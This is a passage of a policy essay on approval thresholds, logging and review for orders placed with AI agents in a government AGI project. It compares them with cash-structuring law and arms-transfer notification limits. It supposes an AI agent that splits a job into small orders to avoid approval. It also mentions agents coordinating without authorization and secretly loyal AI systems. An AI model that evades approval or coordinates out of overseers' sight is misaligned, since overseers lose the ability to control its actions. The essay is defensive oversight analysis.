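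The charter could also require officials to state the size of the whole job when they place the first order, and to correct the figure if the job grows. An official who declares 8,000 profiles while holding a plan for 200,000 has made a false statement, which is easier to prove than a purpose to evade. This requirement wouldn't catch an official with no fixed plan, but the running totals would still apply.

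### Who keeps the log and who hears of suspected evasion

Forethought wants agencies to be required to keep comprehensive logs of government AI use as federal records. It also wants software to report suspicious behavior automatically to bodies such as congressional committees or the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. AI companies are badly placed to do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

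An aggregate trigger would be useless in an agency that stops monitoring projects once it has approved them, and governments may have little of this oversight in place. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) reports interviews with six officials at six German agencies. Few of the agencies had logging or oversight rules specific to AI, and they generally didn't treat governance as continuing after approval. Six interviews are too few to represent governments in general.

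The log should record what agents did rather than rely on their descriptions of it, as Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor to do. At least one complete copy should be outside the control of the people who place the orders. Switching off the logging, raising a threshold or replacing a reviewer should require approval, however small the change, because an official planning to split orders might start with such a change.

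Reports of suspected evasion should go to at least two bodies at once, such as an inspector general and a congressional committee, in case one of them is under the official's influence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests letting employees raise safety concerns through a representative so that they can remain anonymous. This arrangement would also help a clerk who suspects a superior. The plan would let any employee pause work over an imminent danger, though a pause of more than an hour would need senior approval. Staff could be given a similar power to stop a suspicious order while someone checks it.

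### What happens at the threshold

The software should hold the order that pushes the total past the threshold until the required bodies consent. It should also show them the earlier orders in that total, because a reviewer who sees only the last order for 300 agents has little reason to object.

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe.

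| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The statement of the combined effect may also have helped, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

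The results also suggest that multi-party approval might block many legitimate requests. If three reviewers decided independently at these rates and all three had to consent, about 17 percent of unsafe requests would get through with the short description, compared with 1.4 percent with the statement of the combined effect. But with that statement, the reviewers would approve only 63 percent of legitimate requests. Real reviewers would often make the same mistakes because they see the same summary, so a third reviewer would probably add less protection than these figures suggest. Reviewers should also be able to ask questions or approve part of an order, which the volunteers could not do.

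Waiting for approval is less necessary when an action is easy to reverse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that engineers could let agents take tentative steps before approval and undo them if approval is denied. This could work for a draft database that nobody can read yet, but not for dismissal letters. If the approving bodies don't answer by a deadline, the order should lapse. Otherwise an official could get an order through by overwhelming them with requests.

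### Approval, review and punishment

The trigger has three consequences, and each needs its own standard of proof. Approval should be required whenever the total crosses the threshold, whatever the official intended. A review should follow when the facts in the log would make a reasonable person suspect evasion. Punishment should require proof that the official knew about the approval rule and divided the work to avoid it.

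Two officials might each order 400 agents every 16 days. One manages a benefits helpline and adds agents in batches because each batch needs testing. The other planned to order 1,200 agents at once, asked a technician how long the counting window lasted, and then placed three smaller orders.

| Consequence | Helpline manager | Official who asked about the window |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the third order | Needed | Needed |
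| Review for suspected evasion | Not needed if the testing schedule explains the dates | Needed |
| Punishment | No | Yes, if the evidence proves the purpose |

The limit on the number running would stop the second official's last order on day 32. The official could still face punishment for the attempt, as a bank customer can under the structuring law.

The approval requirement can't depend on proof of the official's purpose, because 1,200 agents could keep running while lawyers argued about it. The lower standard of proof for a review is acceptable only if the review is short and the official can explain the orders promptly.

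### When AI agents divide the work

Suppose an official asks one AI agent to compile 200,000 profiles, and the agent divides the job into 25 orders for other agents. The agent may do this only to finish faster, and the official may never learn how it divided the job. The approval requirement still works, because the log can count all 25 orders towards the official's original instruction. Punishing someone for splitting the job is harder, because that depends on whose purpose in splitting it counts.

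If the official told the agent to keep each order small so that nobody else would have to consent, the purpose was the official's, whether software or a clerk carried out the plan.

But the official may have asked only for the profiles by Friday, and the agent may have worked out that small orders avoid a delay. The agent might have recorded that as its reason. In that case the official had no purpose of evading the rule, and punishing the agent would make little sense. The operator should stop the agent, combine the orders, send them for approval and find out why the agent avoided the rule. An official who learns what happened and lets the work continue should be responsible from then on.

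An outsider could also have planted the instruction, as in the invoice example. The outsider would then have the purpose to evade, and the official and the operator would at most have been careless.

These distinctions could reward officials for not knowing what their agents do. An official could set impossible deadlines, never read the agents' records and benefit from whatever the agents did. The charter could make officials responsible for checking how their agents divided a large job, and suspend the access of officials who repeatedly fail to check. That penalty wouldn't require proof of purpose, so it should be much milder than the penalty for deliberate splitting.

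The operator also needs a duty, since it runs the agents and holds their records. The collective-knowledge doctrine could apply to those records. It would again require flagrant indifference, because thousands of agents will produce more records than anyone can read.

An aggregate trigger depends on tracing each order to a person. *AI Security Priorities* lists short-lived identities among the special difficulties of controlling what agents may do. An agent might exist for a few minutes, place one order and disappear. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) says that keeping consistent records when agents delegate to other agents is an unsolved problem. Hossain and colleagues' monitor classifies an action as "unknown" when the evidence is incomplete, and its strict setting blocks such actions. A charter could likewise require that a serious order be held if the operator can't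 trace it to a human instruction.

### Where the comparison with cash is weakest

Besides lacking a common unit, AGI orders can do irreversible harm, so the trigger has to hold them in advance instead of reporting them later. Orders placed before the threshold is crossed still go through. In the first example, 900 agents are already running when the software stops the fourth order. If 900 agents could do irreversible harm, the trigger has failed. The threshold must therefore be low enough that an official who used the whole allowance with the worst intentions could do only tolerable damage. Treasury did not have to meet this standard when it set the $10,000 threshold.

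The bunching test would also be much weaker, because it needs large numbers. Suppose an AGI project receives 2,000 serious orders a year, and 8 percent of them, or 160, would normally fall just below the threshold. Chance would often change that number by 12 or more in either direction. An official who split one large job into four orders would add only four, too few to distinguish from chance. Reviewers would have to look for connections between particular orders.

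The most serious difference is that the state would be policing itself. US arms exports are a useful comparison because the administration must notify Congress of transfers above certain values, which for most countries are $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other items. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates below these thresholds since January 2017. Their total value was an estimated $11.2 billion, or about $2.7 million each on average.

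Some of these transfers included parts for precision-guided munitions. Members of Congress had placed holds on larger transfers of similar items because of civilian deaths in Yemen. The smaller transfers were lawful because the department didn't have to notify Congress of them. The department replied that the holds were informal and not binding. The inspector general did not find that anyone had split a large transfer to avoid Congress, and many of the 4,221 transfers may have been unrelated. But a threshold that applies to each transfer separately lets billions of dollars in weapons through without formal notice, whether or not anyone intends to evade it.

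Something similar happened under the next administration. Mendoza (2024), in *US quietly approves more than 100 sales of weapons to Israel*, relays a Washington Post report that members of Congress learned of the sales in a classified briefing. Each sale was below the value that requires individual notification, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Quietly Approved 100 Arms Sales to Israel since October 7*. A State Department spokesman replied that the administration had followed the procedures Congress had set, and had discussed arms transfers to Israel with Congress more than 200 times. Lawmakers may well have learned a good deal from this informal contact, but the administration could decide how much to tell them.

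The president can also waive the waiting period for sales above the threshold by declaring an emergency, as the Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale* explains. The law doesn't define "emergency". In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved nearly $9 billion in transfers without the standard congressional review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026). The administration was rushing air defense missiles to the region while a ceasefire in the Iran war looked fragile, so speed may have been important. An AGI charter will also need an emergency exception, but it should expire within days unless the approving bodies extend it. Emergency orders should still count towards the total.

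The 2020 review also shows how vulnerable an internal watchdog can be. The inspector general, Steve Linick, lost his job before his office finished the review. The department then withheld significant parts of the classified annex from Congress, including information needed to understand the annex's finding and recommendation. The review doesn't include the reason for Linick's removal, but whatever it was, an official under investigation should have no power to dismiss the investigator or edit the findings.

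A leader who controls the government may also control the log and the prosecutors. In the United States, the president can also pardon people for federal crimes, so an official who splits orders on the president's behalf may have little fear of punishment. An approval requirement offers more protection if the software can't carry out an order without consent from bodies the president doesn't control, because a pardon can't replace that consent.

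*AI-enabled coups* accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but argues that they are still worth having because other powerful people may resist their removal and many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is a good argument about opportunists. However, a determined leader with loyal technicians could replace the software itself. Foreign partners might make this harder. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favors a project run by a coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting power. If one partner's consent were technically necessary, a national leader couldn't obtain it by dismissing an official at home.

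### What an AGI project could do better than a banking system

An AGI project would in some ways have an easier task than FinCEN, which depends on thousands of institutions for its reports. A single operator could log every order and see the total before the next one runs. With a few thousand serious orders a year, reviewers could read them all, which no investigator could do with 20 million cash reports.

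AI agents may also be easier to audit than people. Forethought points out that agents reason in words and create records as they work, which other AI systems can search. A bank customer who splits deposits doesn't usually write down why. But the operator can't assume that agents will act separately or use only approved channels. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes many agents acting together in ways nobody had authorized.

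Relying on a single operator also conflicts with another safeguard. *AI-enabled coups* advises against putting all AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and it recommends that the military buy AI from several independent providers. If one provider's systems were secretly loyal to someone, the others could still resist. But an official could then split orders among providers, and each would see only its own share, just as a bank sees only the cash deposited with it. The providers would need to report their orders to a common log, kept by someone independent of both the government and the providers.
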